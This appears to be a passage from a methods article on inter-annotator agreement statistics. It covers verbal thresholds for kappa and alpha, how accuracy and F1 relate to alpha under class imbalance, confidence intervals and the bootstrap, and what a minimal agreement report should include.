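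Landis and Koch's 1977 verbal scale for kappa became the best-known convention in medicine. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. A researcher who uses it would therefore call a coefficient of 0.65 substantial, while one who follows Krippendorff would consider the same value too low even for tentative conclusions.

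Klie and colleagues point out that no theory supports either set of boundaries. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.80 ensured annotation of reasonable quality. However, they note that researchers have built useful collections of annotated dialogue with values around 0.70, and they oppose making any threshold a condition for publication. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against verbal labels altogether, partly because a level of agreement that is acceptable for tracking a recreational runner's heart rate may be too low for medical care.

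Many researchers don't interpret their agreement scores. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that reported agreement, about half gave the value without comment and 16% cited a published range. Some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. Most of the alpha values were below 0.67.

The cut-offs can't be applied to accuracy or F1, which have different chance levels. With two classes, these are the scores that correspond to an alpha of 0.667 and 0.80:

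| Share of the rarer class | Accuracy at 0.667 | Accuracy at 0.80 | Rare-class F1 at 0.667 | Rare-class F1 at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.700 | 0.820 |
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.670 | 0.802 |

An accuracy of 0.95 corresponds to an alpha well above the higher cut-off if the classes are balanced, but far below the lower one if only 1% of labels are in the rare class. F1 for a very rare class is close to alpha, so applying the cut-offs to it does little harm.

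To meet Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 for alpha, macro-F1 over two classes has to reach 0.833 and 0.90 respectively, regardless of how common each class is. A macro-F1 of 0.80 converts to an alpha of 0.60, which is below both cut-offs.

### How uncertain is a coefficient?

For the five obstetricians who each judged 20 heart-rate traces, the multi-observer version of Cohen's kappa is 0.45. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67, which runs from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. The F1 estimate for "abnormal" is 0.66, and its interval is also wide, at 0.47 to 0.86.

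The choice of observers also affects kappa. Obstetrician E called 12 traces abnormal, while the others called between 6 and 9 abnormal. Without E, kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.75, outside the original interval.

Skewed labels make alpha less certain. The skewed and balanced tables both have 1,000 messages and 80 disagreements, so the margin of error for accuracy is about 0.02 in each. For alpha, the standard approximation gives an interval of 0.47 to 0.64 on the skewed table and 0.81 to 0.87 on the balanced one. Only 140 messages in the skewed table have a "harmful" label from either annotator, and these largely determine alpha.

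Many samples are much smaller. In Klie and colleagues' collection, the median sample was 200 items when agreement was measured on only part of a dataset. If 200 messages had the same proportions as the skewed table, the interval for alpha would be about 0.36 to 0.75, too wide to show whether alpha was above or below 0.667.

Lovell and colleagues warn that this kind of uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers. For example, the cautious and bold classifiers differ by 0.01 in kappa and 0.06 in MCC, but the margin of error for the bold classifier alone is about 0.09 on both measures. Neither ranking is reliable, so the choice between kappa and MCC may matter less than collecting more examples of harmful messages.

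Researchers can usually calculate an interval from a standard error, but this works poorly when agreement is very high. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest alternatives such as the bootstrap when a coefficient is above about 0.90, because it cannot exceed 1 and its distribution becomes lopsided. To bootstrap a coefficient, researchers:

1. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each item keeps all its labels.
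2. Recalculate the coefficient.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends the bootstrap for alpha in general because alpha's distribution is unknown. The bootstrap is also convenient for F1 scores averaged over pairs of annotators, because their standard error has no simple formula. To compare two classifiers, researchers can recalculate both scores on each bootstrap sample and report an interval for the difference.

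The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of data. Vanbelle and colleagues consider it difficult to get a good confidence interval by any method with two observers and fewer than about 30 patients. They also warn that some statistical packages print a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is 0, and that intervals computed from it tend to be too narrow.

It is better to plan the sample size in advance. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that researchers who expect raw agreement of 0.80, with 35% of traces abnormal, need 144 traces with three observers or 95 with eight to get an interval no wider than 0.10.

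### A minimum report

A reader can check almost any claim about agreement if researchers publish six things:

- The full matrix of label pairs. With more than two annotators, this should be every annotator's label for every item.
- The class shares of each source.
- Raw agreement.
- F1 for every class.
- One named coefficient with its confidence interval, and the distances between labels if they have an order.
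- The number of ties and missing labels, and which scores include them.

With two sources, readers can calculate the other scores from the matrix, but most won't. For data like that in the skewed table, all six items fit in a short paragraph.

The last item on the list matters because excluding ties and missing labels can both change a score, as excluding ties did for the AI judges. If one annotator had skipped 40 of the 80 disputed messages, alpha on the remaining 960 would be 0.73 instead of 0.56. Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing, but the result is still biased if annotators skip the hardest items.

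In a 2026 review of agreement measurement in language research, James likewise calls confidence intervals essential, rejects universal thresholds, and asks researchers to account for missing labels and class imbalance. James also wants researchers to go beyond the minimum report by describing the annotators' training and backgrounds, showing how widely the labels for each item vary, and giving evidence that the labels are valid, such as examples of ambiguous cases.

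The review recommends analysing disagreement by class but doesn't specifically recommend reporting the full matrix. Its summary table could also mislead someone choosing a coefficient for skewed data. It rates Fleiss's kappa as highly sensitive to class imbalance and alpha as only moderately sensitive, but the two coefficients are almost equal when there are two annotators and no missing labels.

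James considers raw agreement a useful baseline, while Klie and colleagues discourage it, especially as the only measure. Of the papers in their collection that reported agreement, about 11% reported only raw agreement. Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone, but it is much more useful when reported with the share of labels in each class.

### Recovering alpha when a paper leaves it out

If a paper gives accuracy and the pooled class shares for the same items, a reader can square the shares, sum the squares to get the expected agreement, and apply the usual correction for chance. For example, if accuracy is 0.88 and three classes have shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and alpha is about (0.88 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.74. A reader cannot recover interval alpha this way, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the differing labels are.

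Papers about classifiers often report class shares only for the reference labels, which can leave a wide range of possible values for alpha. If accuracy is 0.92 and 10% of the reference labels are "harmful", the classifier may have marked anywhere from 2% to 18% of the messages as harmful. The pooled share of "harmful" is then between 6% and 14%, so alpha is between 0.29 and 0.67.

With two classes, the F1 for one of them removes this uncertainty. Its pooled share is

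p = (1 − accuracy)/[2 × (1 − F1)]

as long as F1 is below 1. With the skewed table's accuracy of 0.92 and F1 of 0.60 for "harmful", p is 0.08/0.80 = 0.10, which is the correct share, and alpha follows from it as before.
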